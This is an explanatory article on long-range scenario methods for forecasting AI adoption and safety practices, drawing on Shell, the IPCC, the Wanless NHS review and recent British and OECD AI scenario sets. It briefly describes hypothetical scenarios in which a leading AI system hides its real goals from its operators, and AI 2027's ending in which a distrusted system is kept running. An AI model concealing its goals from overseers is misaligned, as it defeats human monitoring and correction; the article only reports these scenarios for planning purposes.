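# Long-range scenario methods for forecasting AI deployment and the adoption of safety practices

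## What an uptake scenario is

An uptake scenario is an explicit story about how fast and how far a technology or practice spreads, with enough numbers to calculate its consequences a decade or more ahead. Governments and companies have used such scenarios to plan for oil shortages, hospital spending and climate change. For artificial intelligence (AI), there are two things to forecast: how much real work AI systems will do by a given year and with what result, and how many of the organisations that build and use those systems will follow safety practices. Safety practices are repeatable measures meant to reduce harm, such as a published safety framework, outside testing or an independent audit.

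### Why one trend line is not enough

The obvious way to forecast decades ahead is to extend a past trend. The American historian Henry Adams did this with coal in 1904. He generalized the rate at which extraction was doubling into a "Law of Acceleration" and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

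Adams's mistake is easy to repeat on a small scale with adoption, the share of possible users who have taken something up. If 10 per cent of firms use a tool and the share doubles every two years, extending the trend gives 80 per cent after six years and 160 per cent after eight, which is impossible. The curve has to bend at some point, usually into a flattened S, and the early figures give very little information about where.

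Trend lines also fail at turning points. Pierre Wack, who ran the department that studied Royal Dutch/Shell's business environment, gives examples in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He reports that in the summer of 1981 the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters had national output growing by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 per cent. By 1984, world oil demand was far outside the range a large oil company had forecast in 1978. Wack chose these cases to make a point, and he concedes that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not, but he objects that they fail in the years when a company most needs them.

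A long horizon makes this worse. If a break with the past has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any one year, a one-year forecast will usually be unaffected. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The 5 per cent is illustrative, but the chance grows with the horizon in the same way for any small yearly risk. So planners who look that far ahead tend to describe several possible futures instead of extrapolating one trend.

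### Scenario, projection and forecast

People often use "scenario", "projection" and "forecast" loosely, which causes much confusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes them. The impacts volume of its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. A projection is what follows if a scenario's assumptions hold, without any claim that they will. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, normally with a probability. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary for users of its climate data, calls a projection a forecast once someone labels it "most likely".

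A scenario for software that reads a photographed receipt and fills in the expense claim might be that the makers of accounting packages bundle it at no extra charge, the tax authority accepts photographs in place of paper, and half of all small firms use the software within ten years. The projection is that, if this happens, small firms save 25 million hours of bookkeeping in the tenth year. A forecast would be that the saving in the tenth year has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 15 million hours.

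Suppose the tax authority insists on paper and hardly anyone buys the software. This counts against the forecast but not against the projection, because the projection's condition was never met. A critic could still argue that the scenario was implausible or the sums were wrong. A conditional forecast combines the two approaches by giving the probability of an outcome if a named scenario occurs, such as an 80 per cent chance of saving more than 15 million hours if the authority accepts photographs.

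In practice, people come to treat scenarios as forecasts without deciding to. According to the mitigation volume of the same *Fourth Assessment Report*, some studies apply the word "scenario" to a best guess. The change can also happen after a scenario is published. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, reports that the panel issued six emissions scenarios in 1992 and explicitly recommended that researchers use the full range, yet many took one high-emission case as their baseline.

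### From capability to outcome

The receipt software example also helps distinguish capability, deployment, adoption and outcome. Capability is what the software can do in tests. It might read 97 in 100 receipts correctly in a laboratory, before anyone uses it on a real claim. Deployment begins when a company releases it and bookkeepers start using it on real claims. Adoption is the share of small firms that have taken it up, perhaps 40 in 100. The outcome is whatever changes as a result, such as hours saved or errors that slip into the accounts. Each step can stall even when the previous one advances quickly. For example, a firm may adopt the software but save no time because a clerk still checks every line by hand.

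*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, draws a similar distinction for AI. According to the report, language models wrote most of the prose, and the researchers directed and checked it. The report separates the first existence of a capability, its operational deployment, and the point at which it measurably affects things like productivity and jobs. The second stage combines release and spread. Separating these is useful for calculations, because release has a date while adoption is a percentage that changes every year.

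Their best example concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. One researcher predicts AGI by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because one is predicting a capability and the other its economic effect. Surveys show a similar gap. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of those 69 years must come from the wording of the questions, so the gap is a poor estimate of how long adoption takes, though it does show how much a forecast can depend on what is being predicted.

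It is uncertain how long the gaps last. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They contrast this with the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the electricity figure measures the time from adoption to outcome, while the ChatGPT figure measures the time from deployment to adoption. ChatGPT's early growth is evidence that software can reach people quickly, but it doesn't show how soon their output rises.

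### The general calculation

An uptake scenario turns into numbers through one multiplication:

outcome in year *t* = people or tasks reached × share adopting × effect per adopter

In symbols, for scenario *s* and year *t*:

Y(s,t) = N(s,t) × a(s,t) × e(s,t)

N is the number of people, firms or tasks for which the technology is available and relevant. The share *a* lies between 0 and 1, and *e* is the average effect on each adopter in that year. All three may differ between scenarios and change over time. The total over a decade is the sum of the ten yearly figures.

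The numbers in this receipt software example are invented. In the middle row, the software reaches a million firms, 40 per cent of them adopt it, and it saves 50 hours per firm. Each factor is a quarter higher in the high row and a fifth lower in the low row.

| Scenario | Firms reached | Share adopting | Hours saved per adopting firm | Hours saved in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800,000 | 32% | 40 | 10.2 million |
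| Middle | 1,000,000 | 40% | 50 | 20.0 million |
| High | 1,250,000 | 50% | 62.5 | 39.1 million |

Each change is modest and defensible, but together they make the high outcome nearly four times the low one. Three increases of 25 per cent multiply to 1.25³ = 1.95, a rise of 95 per cent rather than 75. At 1,600 working hours a year, the time saved equals the work of about 6,400 full-time bookkeepers in the low row and about 24,400 in the high row.

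The formula helps people find out what they disagree about. Two analysts whose answers differ fourfold can compare their values for N, *a* and *e* in turn, and may find that they disagree only about how many hours a firm saves.

It can also mislead, mostly because the factors depend on one another. More accurate software would probably raise both the share adopting and the hours saved, making the all-high row more likely than if the factors were independent. Wider adoption can also lower the average hours saved. If the first 40 per cent of firms save 50 hours each and the next 10 per cent, which handle few receipts, save only 20, the average falls to 44 hours. With a million firms, the total saving is then 22 million hours, whereas keeping the old average would give 25 million. If firms need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, as factories did with electricity, *e* should start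 low and grow with the time since adoption.

The same multiplication works for safety practices. N is now the number of AI developers or of systems in use, *a* is the share that follow the practice, and *e* is the harm each one avoids by following it. That harm is much harder to quantify than hours of bookkeeping.

### Where the method came from

Scenario planning began as a military technique. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, traces it to the years after the Second World War and to Herman Kahn, who refined it as a strategist at RAND. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Scenarios were meant to counter "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the year 2000 would be much like 1965, and the text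 states explicitly that they are not predictive devices. Shell took up the idea around 1970, when its planning system looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. By Wack's account, a set of scenarios from September 1972 warned management of an oil supply disruption in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, and Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the warning. Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history that draws on the scenario archives, treats the story of corporate foresight as partly myth and argues that Shell used scenarios to answer claims that oil was a limited resource. Even a friendlier article in Harvard Business Review (2013) holds that the practice was never really about prediction. Shell's single success, with the date wrong by about two years, is weak evidence that scenarios work as forecasts.

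Climate research made the method heavily quantitative. The IPCC's first set, from around 1990, had four emissions scenarios for use in climate models. By 2000 there were 40, organised around four storylines. The later Shared Socioeconomic Pathways pair each narrative of how the world might develop with figures for factors such as population and economic growth, which separate models then use to calculate emissions.

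### Stories, numbers and the two together

Many scenarios are still entirely or almost entirely narrative. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It also considered a question about "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion weekly users, but left it out because it saw uptake as a consequence of the other answers. That choice is reasonable for a policymaker who wants to know which kinds of world to prepare for, but the scenarios give no year-by-year path of adoption, so they can't be used to calculate how much AI adds to output in 2035.

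The other extreme is numbers without a story. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of methods, found that many of them generate alternative futures but give very little attention to writing the stories. Wack's example is a pair of possible oil prices for 1995, $20 or $40 a barrel. He thought this useless to a manager because it restates an uncertainty everybody already knew about and doesn't explain why either price would occur.

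Shell's 1972 scenarios show what a story adds to the figures. In one scenario, oil supply grew enough to meet the demand expected in 1985. The figures alone could have passed for an ordinary optimistic case, but Wack's team spelled out the conditions they required. Saudi Arabia would have to pump 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Producing countries would have to sell oil for money they could not usefully spend. Because there would be no spare capacity, there could also be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario, and its improbability did more to convince Shell's managers that a disruption was coming than the main scenarios could have done alone.

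Uptake scenarios combine the two forms, as the Wanless Review of British health spending did in 2002. The numbers also constrain the story. If the tax authority in the receipt example accepts photographs, that event has to change the number of firms reached, the share adopting or the hours saved, and by a stated amount. An event that changes none of these may make the story more vivid but doesn't affect the result.

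### Two assumptions underneath

An uptake scenario can easily rest on two unstated assumptions. The first is that change is gradual. N, *a* and *e* in any year lie close to their values the year before, so a smooth curve can join the present to the final year. This rules out a discontinuity, which is a jump that puts a measure well ahead of its earlier trend. Sarma and colleagues state a related assumption explicitly. Their analysis largely supposes that the current trajectory of investment, scaling and improvement in AI will persist, even if at varying rates.

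The second assumption is that safety practices spread as the technology does. Let *b*(t) be the share of developers or users who follow some practice, such as outside testing. Under this assumption, *b*(t) rises with *a*(t), so a forecast of AI adoption also serves as a forecast of precautions. The Centre for Future Generations does not assume this and treats guardrails against misuse as a separate yes-or-no question. A numerical scenario that also avoids the assumption needs a separate curve for *b*(t), with its own speed, midpoint and ceiling (the highest share the practice will ever reach).

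## A complete example: the Wanless Review of British health spending

In March 2001 Gordon Brown, then Britain's chancellor, asked the former bank chief executive Derek Wanless to work out what the National Health Service (NHS) would need over the next two decades. In *Securing our Future Health*, Wanless (2002) set out three scenarios and projected health spending as a share of national income in 2022-23 under each. That period is now over, so we can check the assumptions as well as the spending totals.

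### Three routes to the same service

All three scenarios lead to the same high-quality service, with a maximum wait of two weeks. They differ in how efficiently the NHS gets there and how healthy its patients are. In "solid progress", the NHS takes up new technology quickly and the country meets its existing public health targets. In "fully engaged", the NHS does equally well and people also take much better care of themselves, so the country beats those targets. In "slow uptake", the NHS responds slowly to its extra money and people's habits don't change. Wanless stated that the scenarios were not forecasts, and he did not intend them to cover every possibility.

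| Input | Solid progress | Slow uptake | Fully engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, first decade | 2% a year, rising to 2.5% | 1.5% a year | 2% a year, rising to 2.5% |
| Productivity growth, second decade | 3% a year | 1.75% a year | 3% a year |
| Medical technology's contribution to spending growth | About 3 points a year | About 2 points a year | About 3 points a year |
| Year by which computing spending doubles | 2003-04 | 2007-08 | 2003-04 |
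| Life expectancy at birth in 2022, men | 80.0 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Life expectancy at birth in 2022, women | 83.8 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| Acute illness among over-65s by 2022 | Down 5% | Up 10% | Down 10% |
| Extra family doctor visits a year, under-65s | One | None | One |

Technology contributes about 3 points a year in every scenario while the NHS catches up with other countries. Its contribution falls to 2 points in the slow uptake scenario only after that.

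Productivity covers both the amount and the quality of care that the NHS gets from its resources. Wanless considered adding up the gains from each source, such as better computing or new roles for nurses, but the data were too poor, so he chose overall rates instead. The lower rate roughly matches the 1.5 per cent a year that the wider service sector had achieved over the previous twenty years, and he regarded it as very pessimistic. The higher rate is split about evenly between better quality and a lower cost for each operation or appointment.

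His estimate for technology was also indirect. Other causes left about 2 points a year of past growth in health spending unexplained, and he attributed this remainder to technology and medical advance. Detailed costings of national treatment plans for five disease areas suggested about 3 points. The model therefore contains no diffusion curve for a particular drug or scanner that a reader could adjust to reflect faster adoption.

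Genetics was the most obvious candidate for a sudden change. The insurer Standard Life Healthcare expected it to significantly affect spending within five to ten years, while BUPA, another insurer, expected a limited effect over the whole period. Wanless added no money for it in any scenario and conceded that this could well prove wrong.

### From doctor's appointments to a national bill

The model calculates the cost of each type of care in three steps:

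activity = baseline activity rate × population × activity adjustment

unit cost = baseline unit cost × unit cost adjustment

total cost = activity × unit cost × total cost adjustment

This is the general calculation of people reached, share adopting and effect per adopter, but with care used per person replacing the share adopting and cost replacing the effect per adopter. The scenario's assumptions enter through the adjustments. For example, more illness raises the activity adjustment, and higher productivity lowers the unit cost adjustment. The total cost adjustment covers changes that Wanless could not divide between the amount of care and its price, including some uses of new technology.

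Family doctor visits are a simple example. People under 65 made about four visits a year in 2002. Under the solid progress scenario they make five by 2022, so the activity adjustment is 1.25 if nothing else changes. For 40 million people, activity is 4 × 40 million × 1.25 = 200 million visits. If a visit costs £20 at first and the unit cost adjustment is 0.9, each visit costs £18 and the bill is £3.6 billion. A total cost adjustment of 1.05 raises it to £3.78 billion. The visit rates are from the review, but the population, the price and the last two adjustments are invented.

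Wanless's team repeated this for types of care that made up over 80 per cent of NHS spending, often in much finer detail. For unplanned hospital admissions for heart disease, they split patients into 84 groups by age (21 bands), sex and whether they were in their last year of life.

Older people's hospital care costs more mainly because more of them are close to death, which is why the last division matters. If people live longer, much of that cost moves to a later year. Without this correction, population change would have added about 0.1 percentage points more a year to spending growth.

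The team then checked whether the NHS could hire enough people to provide the care. They estimated that the solid progress scenario required 62,000 more doctors in England, and that existing recruitment plans would leave a shortfall of about 25,000 after twenty years. Moving a fifth of the work of family doctors and junior doctors to specially trained nurses would close the gap, but those nurses take longer over each patient, so the NHS would then be short of nurses. Passing an eighth of the nurses' work to health care assistants would solve that, but would require almost 70,000 more assistants on top of the 74,000 already in the scenario. Wanless thought that recruiting so many might be difficult. The cost model alone would not have revealed these staffing problems, because it multiplies the number of appointments by a price regardless of whether staff are available to provide them.

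### The results and what drives them

Wanless projected total health spending, public and private, as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP):

| Scenario | 2002-03 | 2007-08 | 2012-13 | 2017-18 | 2022-23 | NHS spending in 2022-23, 2002-03 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid progress | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 11.1 | £161 billion |
| Slow uptake | 7.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 12.5 | £184 billion |
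| Fully engaged | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.6 | £154 billion |

NHS spending started at £68 billion, so it more than doubles in every scenario. About two thirds of the growth comes from improving quality, which all three scenarios assume. This shared assumption also explains why the scenarios hardly differ in the first five years.

Slow uptake is the most expensive scenario and has the worst health, even though the NHS buys less new technology in it. By rough arithmetic, low productivity accounts for most of the extra cost, and slower technology offsets part of it. Over twenty years, the productivity assumptions compound to a gain of 68 per cent in solid progress and 38 per cent in slow uptake, so the same care costs 1.68 ÷ 1.38, or about 1.216 times as much in slow uptake. Slower technology takes one point a year off the bill's growth for about ten years, which multiplies the bill by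 0.905. Demand for care, mostly from sicker older people, grows 0.24 points a year faster than in solid progress, which multiplies the bill by 1.049 over the full period. Multiplying the three factors gives 1.15, close to the actual ratio of £184 billion to £161 billion, which is 1.14.

Wanless also varied productivity on its own. In the solid progress scenario, health spending reaches 11.1 per cent of GDP. If productivity grows one percentage point a year more slowly, spending reaches 13.1 per cent, and if it grows one point faster, spending reaches 9.4 per cent.

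Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces both figures. Wanless assumed private spending would stay at 1.2 per cent of GDP throughout, which leaves 9.9 per cent for the NHS. Growth of 1 per cent a year for twenty years multiplies the starting value by 1.01²⁰ = 1.22.

- **One point slower:** 9.9 × 1.22 = 12.1, plus 1.2 for private spending, gives 13.3 per cent.
- **One point faster:** 9.9 ÷ 1.22 = 8.1, plus 1.2, gives 9.3 per cent.

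Despite the model's detail, its answer to this question depends almost entirely on one compounded number that Wanless chose by judgement. Raising or lowering that number by a point gives results that span 3.7 percentage points of GDP, almost twice the 1.9 points between the cheapest and most expensive scenarios. A reader who took the three scenarios as the limits of what might happen would have been far too confident.

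By contrast, the number and age of patients matter little. Wanless tested one population of over 67 million with relatively few old people and another of 61.5 million with more. Population change added 0.71 percentage points a year to spending growth in the first case and 0.62 in the second, a difference that changes the bill by less than 2 per cent over twenty years. Estimates of AI's economic effects also depend on an assumed productivity gain, so it makes sense to test that number before refining the others.

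### What happened

The King's Fund, a health think tank, commissioned a five-year follow-up from a team that included Wanless. *Our Future Health Secured?* (Appleby, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) examined what the extra money had bought, and *The long and winding road ahead for the NHS* (Public Finance magazine, 2007) summarises the findings. Spending had followed the 2002 recommendations almost exactly, but this did not show which scenario the country was in, because all three scenarios put NHS spending at £96 billion or £97 billion by 2007-08.

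Productivity was a better test, and the NHS did badly on it. The two cheaper scenarios assumed that unit costs would fall by 1 per cent a year in the first five years. Instead, they rose by about 10 per cent for hospital admissions and by 6.1 per cent for outpatient care. Higher pay and prices absorbed almost half of the extra £43 billion spent over the period, but Public Finance does not state how much of the rise in unit costs they caused, so it is unclear how far the NHS fell short on productivity. The Department of Health did estimate that cheap statins, which help prevent heart attacks and strokes, had prolonged enough lives for the NHS to just about meet the quality part of the productivity assumption. Even so, the article rates overall productivity as "slow uptake or worse".

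Obesity turned out even worse. In 2002, 17 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women were obese. The solid progress scenario had these rates falling to 6 and 8 per cent, slow uptake left them unchanged, and none of the three scenarios allowed for a rise. By 2007, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer, Wanless was citing predictions that a third of men and 28 per cent of women would be obese by 2010. PharmaTimes' *Wanless report* describes obesity in 2007 as already much higher than the least ambitious projections of 2002.

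Public Finance rates other areas more favourably. It places life expectancy, exercise and efforts to help people stop smoking on the solid progress path, and cancer survival and infant mortality between solid progress and slow uptake. Different parts of the health system were following different scenarios.

The longer comparison comes from a commission on the future of the NHS set up by the medical journal The BMJ. In *NHS funding for a secure future*, Appleby, Leng and Marshall (2024) report that total health spending reached 10.2 per cent of GDP in 2019, close to the fully engaged path. But they conclude that performance was more like the slow uptake scenario, because the NHS had not achieved the sustained productivity growth that the fully engaged path's low spending depended on, and the public had not become as healthy as Wanless had hoped.

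### How the total came out nearly right

Even the match in total spending is less impressive when private and public spending are compared separately. Appleby and colleagues put the private share of health spending at roughly a fifth throughout. If that holds for 2019, private spending was about 2 per cent of GDP and public spending about 8.2 per cent. In the fully engaged scenario, private spending was 1.2 per cent and public spending 9.4 per cent.

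| Share of GDP | Fully engaged, 2017-18 and 2022-23 | 2019, estimated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 9.4 | 8.2 | −1.2 |
| Private | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Total | 10.6 | 10.2 | −0.4 |

The two errors partly cancel, so the total looks more accurate than either component. Some of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Appleby and colleagues put private spending at 1.6 per cent of GDP in 2000, already above Wanless's starting figure. But choosing a later year doesn't solve the problem. In 2022 NHS spending was 9.3 per cent of GDP, almost exactly the fully engaged figure, but private spending was 2.1 per cent. The total was about 11.4 per cent, above the solid progress figure, and 2022 came soon after exceptional spending on covid-19.

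NHS spending grew by an average of 1.2 per cent a year after inflation between 2010 and 2020. The figures in Wanless's fully engaged scenario work out at about 3.2 per cent a year for the same period.

The spending total was a poor test of the model for a more basic reason. Wanless calculated the cost of a fixed standard of care, but in practice the government set the budget and the standard of care depended on what the money could buy. Actual spending therefore mainly reflects what ministers decided to spend, and the review influenced that decision, so the early match was partly a result of the review itself. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the government accepted Wanless's conclusions and announced average real growth of 7.3 per cent a year for the next five years.

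Even that influence is hard to isolate. The Health Foundation, a health charity, points out that in January 2000, before the review began, the prime minister had already announced a target of matching average European Union health spending by 2005. Ministers might have raised spending considerably without any model.

If the NHS gets the budget projected in a scenario but not the productivity growth, patients receive less care than the scenario assumed. For example, if the NHS gets the £154 billion projected for 2022-23 in the fully engaged scenario, but its productivity has grown only at the slow uptake rate, it can buy only what £127 billion would have bought at the assumed productivity, or about 18 per cent less care. Someone who scored the projection on spending alone would count this as a success. Comparing unit costs, waiting times and obesity with their assumed values, as well as spending,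 would show which parts of the projection had failed. Unit costs and waiting times would show this while there was still time to change the budget.

The cheapest scenario, fully engaged, also became the standard for judging policy, a status Wanless had not given it in 2002. The initial growth of 7.3 per cent was, if anything, the slow uptake figure, since the other two scenarios had 7.1 per cent. But the prime minister, the chancellor and the health secretary then jointly commissioned a second report from Wanless, on public health. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), it advised on whether current action was consistent with the fully engaged scenario.

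A government could reasonably choose the fully engaged scenario as a goal for public health, but it would be risky to budget for that scenario's low cost before its conditions are met. Public Finance reports that by September 2007, few people in the NHS expected funding to grow by more than 3 per cent a year after inflation. Wanless warned that even the fully engaged scenario required at least 4.4 per cent, assuming productivity gains that the NHS had so far failed to make.

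## Choosing the question, the horizon and the set of scenarios

Gordon Brown gave Wanless his question and his horizon. Most people who write AI scenarios have to choose both themselves, and then decide which uncertainties should distinguish the scenarios.

### The question, the user and the horizon

"How will AI affect Britain?" is too broad a question for a set of scenarios, because almost any uncertainty is relevant to it. A better question is "What share of British firms will use AI in 2040, and what share of the systems they use will have passed an outside safety test?" It specifies what to count, in which population and for what year. It also narrows the uncertainties to things like the price and reliability of AI systems, the law, and whether buyers ask for test results.

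The choice also depends on who will use the scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for use across the British government. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to know how the health system would deploy AI and capture value from it, so it assumed highly capable AI and kept only the three scenarios that include it. That suits the department's question, but those three scenarios can't show how a plan that relies on AI to relieve staff shortages would fare if AI progress slowed.

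The horizon should match how long the decision's effects will last. A department renewing a three-year software contract can stop at 2030, but one deciding how many doctors to train has to look much further ahead.

### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how the office went from a list of uncertainties to a few scenarios in its first set. The team consulted more than 70 experts and worked quickly, because the scenarios had to feed into the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

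The team listed 27 small uncertainties, such as whether AI can improve itself and how the public feels about AI, and grouped them into five large ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It left out trends that experts considered fairly certain, such as further capability gains over the next few years, and treated them as background to every scenario.

The team then gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To discard the incoherent ones, it used general morphological analysis, a method for listing the possible outcomes of each uncertainty and checking which can occur together. Five outcomes are hard to judge at once, so the method compares them two at a time. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, which makes 40 comparisons.

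Rejecting one pairing removes the 8 of the 32 combinations that contain it. Suppose the experts decide that unsafe AI can't coexist with heavy use, because firms would stop buying it. That leaves 24 combinations. If they also decide that unsafe AI can't coexist with close global cooperation, only four more are removed, because the first decision already ruled out the other four with that pairing, and 20 remain. The actual checks left 13, and the experts then voted to help pick the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

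This makes it hard to overlook a strange but possible combination, but it has weaknesses. Each extreme covers several things at once. For example, the "higher use" outcome includes positive public feeling about AI, so a world where everyone uses AI but resents it doesn't clearly fit anywhere. The vote also selected scenarios for contrast rather than likelihood, and the team deliberately excluded any largely favourable future. The fact that most of the five scenarios go badly therefore doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

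### What changed in 2026

The June 2026 update made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty. It had been part of "use", so a high score there could mean either that many people used AI or that many had lost their jobs to it. The update also defined each axis on a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations across the six axes. The office had built its 2023 scenarios from pairs of extremes and scored them from 1 to 5 only after they were finished. In the update, it kept many of the old themes but rewrote every story.

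| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the narratives, and the chart descriptions differ from them by about a point in a few places. The scale is relative, so a capability score of 1 still means AI systems substantially better than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use.

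In Slow Burn, firms use AI but give it little access or autonomy because of legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition, so it adds very little to growth. Defenders generally keep pace with AI-enabled attackers. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, let firms in finance, technology and similar sectors go much further. Openness also makes safeguards easy to remove, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

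Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy share a faster path of AI development, in which AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still direct and review most of the work, unemployment stays stable, and earlier accidents have pushed developers and governments to improve safety. In Transformation Economy, firms hand whole projects to AI and unemployment reaches recession levels. AI systems in this scenario generally do what their operators intend, though serious misuse continues. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task, an arms race speeds up adoption, and the leading system hides its real goals from the people running it.

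Adoption and security are almost uncorrelated across the five scenarios (about −0.04), so the set avoids the assumption that safety spreads along with the technology. But the security score measures how AI systems behave and how much harm they cause, not how many developers follow a given practice. The top score, in Augmented Growth, could come from every developer paying for outside tests or from a few very effective techniques.

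Capability and adoption are much more closely related, with a correlation of about 0.67. This correlation results from how the set was designed and isn't evidence about the world. The Government Office for Science generally assumed that higher capability would drive adoption, though it acknowledges that the two could diverge. In all three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. The 2023 set, by contrast, included a scenario with capability at 5 and use at 2.

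Dropping that combination was odd. The update itself cites estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the longest software tasks AI could complete with a success rate of about 50% grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It also reports that only about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. A planner using this set should add a sixth scenario in which capability is high and adoption stays low.

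### Varying only the pace, or telling one story

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes a simpler approach, with four main scenarios that differ only in how fast AI improves. One of its measures is the time horizon, which here means the length of task that AI completes in at least half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

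| Scenario | Assumption | Time horizon for software by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The scenarios form a simple order, and their numbers let anyone compare them with later results. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published the paper in February 2026. By then, METR's estimate of 12 hours was already three times the figure for 2030 in Progress Stalls. AI could still plateau at a higher level, so the scenario remains possible, but its number was already out of date, which readers could not have seen if the scenario had been purely verbal.

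The drawback of this simplicity is that the scenarios don't describe how adoption, jobs or safety practices would develop. Hobbs and colleagues mention that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow public adoption, but they don't develop this into a scenario. They also add eight variants in which some abilities lag behind or run ahead of others, such as a "Forgetful AI" that is creative but learns poorly after its release.

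*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a single detailed storyline. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems increasingly speed up its own research, and it splits into two endings in late 2027. In one, the company continues at full speed with a system it has reason to distrust, and in the other, it slows down and rebuilds the system so people can monitor it more easily.

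A storyline like *AI 2027* has to explain how each event leads to the next, which a table of scores does not. *AI 2027* also includes decisions about safety, and it is specific enough that its authors have since graded its early predictions. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Readers can easily overlook this because they tend to find detailed stories more convincing. *AI 2027* also concentrates on the leading developers, so it offers little help in forecasting how quickly ordinary firms will adopt AI.

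For a long-range uptake scenario, it would be better to use these designs together than to choose only one. The OECD's paths can supply the capability figures, the British method can combine them with different levels of adoption and safety, and a storyline can test whether a chosen combination could come about. None of the three designs provides probabilities for its scenarios, although the Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters how likely each of three scenarios is.

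### Leaving policy out

Both British sets exclude any new action by the British government so that officials can test a draft policy against each scenario without other imagined policies affecting the result. The Government Office for Science acknowledged in its first set that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030.

Leaving new laws out of the scenarios is useful for testing a policy but works badly for forecasting safety practices, because laws are one of the main reasons developers adopt them. Suppose 20 developers sell AI systems in a country and 6 of them, or 30 per cent, pay for outside tests voluntarily. A new law then requires tests from the ten largest, and nine comply. If three of the other ten still test voluntarily, the total is 12 developers, or 60 per cent. A scenario without the law would put the share at 30 per cent, half the true figure.

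The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, allies including Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The scenario with the best security therefore seems to depend on the kind of government action that the set is supposed to leave out.

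A better approach is to calculate each scenario twice, once without a specified law and once with it in force from a stated date. Officials can still test their own ideas against the version without the law, and forecasters can see how much the law changes the result.

### Stopping at 2030

Many AI scenarios end in 2030 because the technology changes so quickly, but scenarios that end then can't distinguish between paths that separate later. Suppose 25 per cent of firms use AI in 2026 and the share rises by 3 points a year, reaching 37 per cent in 2030. By 2040 the share would be 67 per cent if it kept rising at that rate, but only 40 per cent if it levelled off in 2031.

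Scenarios that look very different in 2030 can turn out to be the same future at different speeds. In the OECD's fastest scenario, each doubling comes 10 per cent faster than the last, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues admit is relatively arbitrary. At 30 per cent, AI would reach that scenario's 2030 level in 2027, and at 3 per cent, in 2034. With no acceleration, it would get there by 2037, provided that limits such as energy supply don't slow progress after 2030. For a question about 2040, then, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates may differ little in capability. They would still differ in how many years firms and regulators have had to respond.

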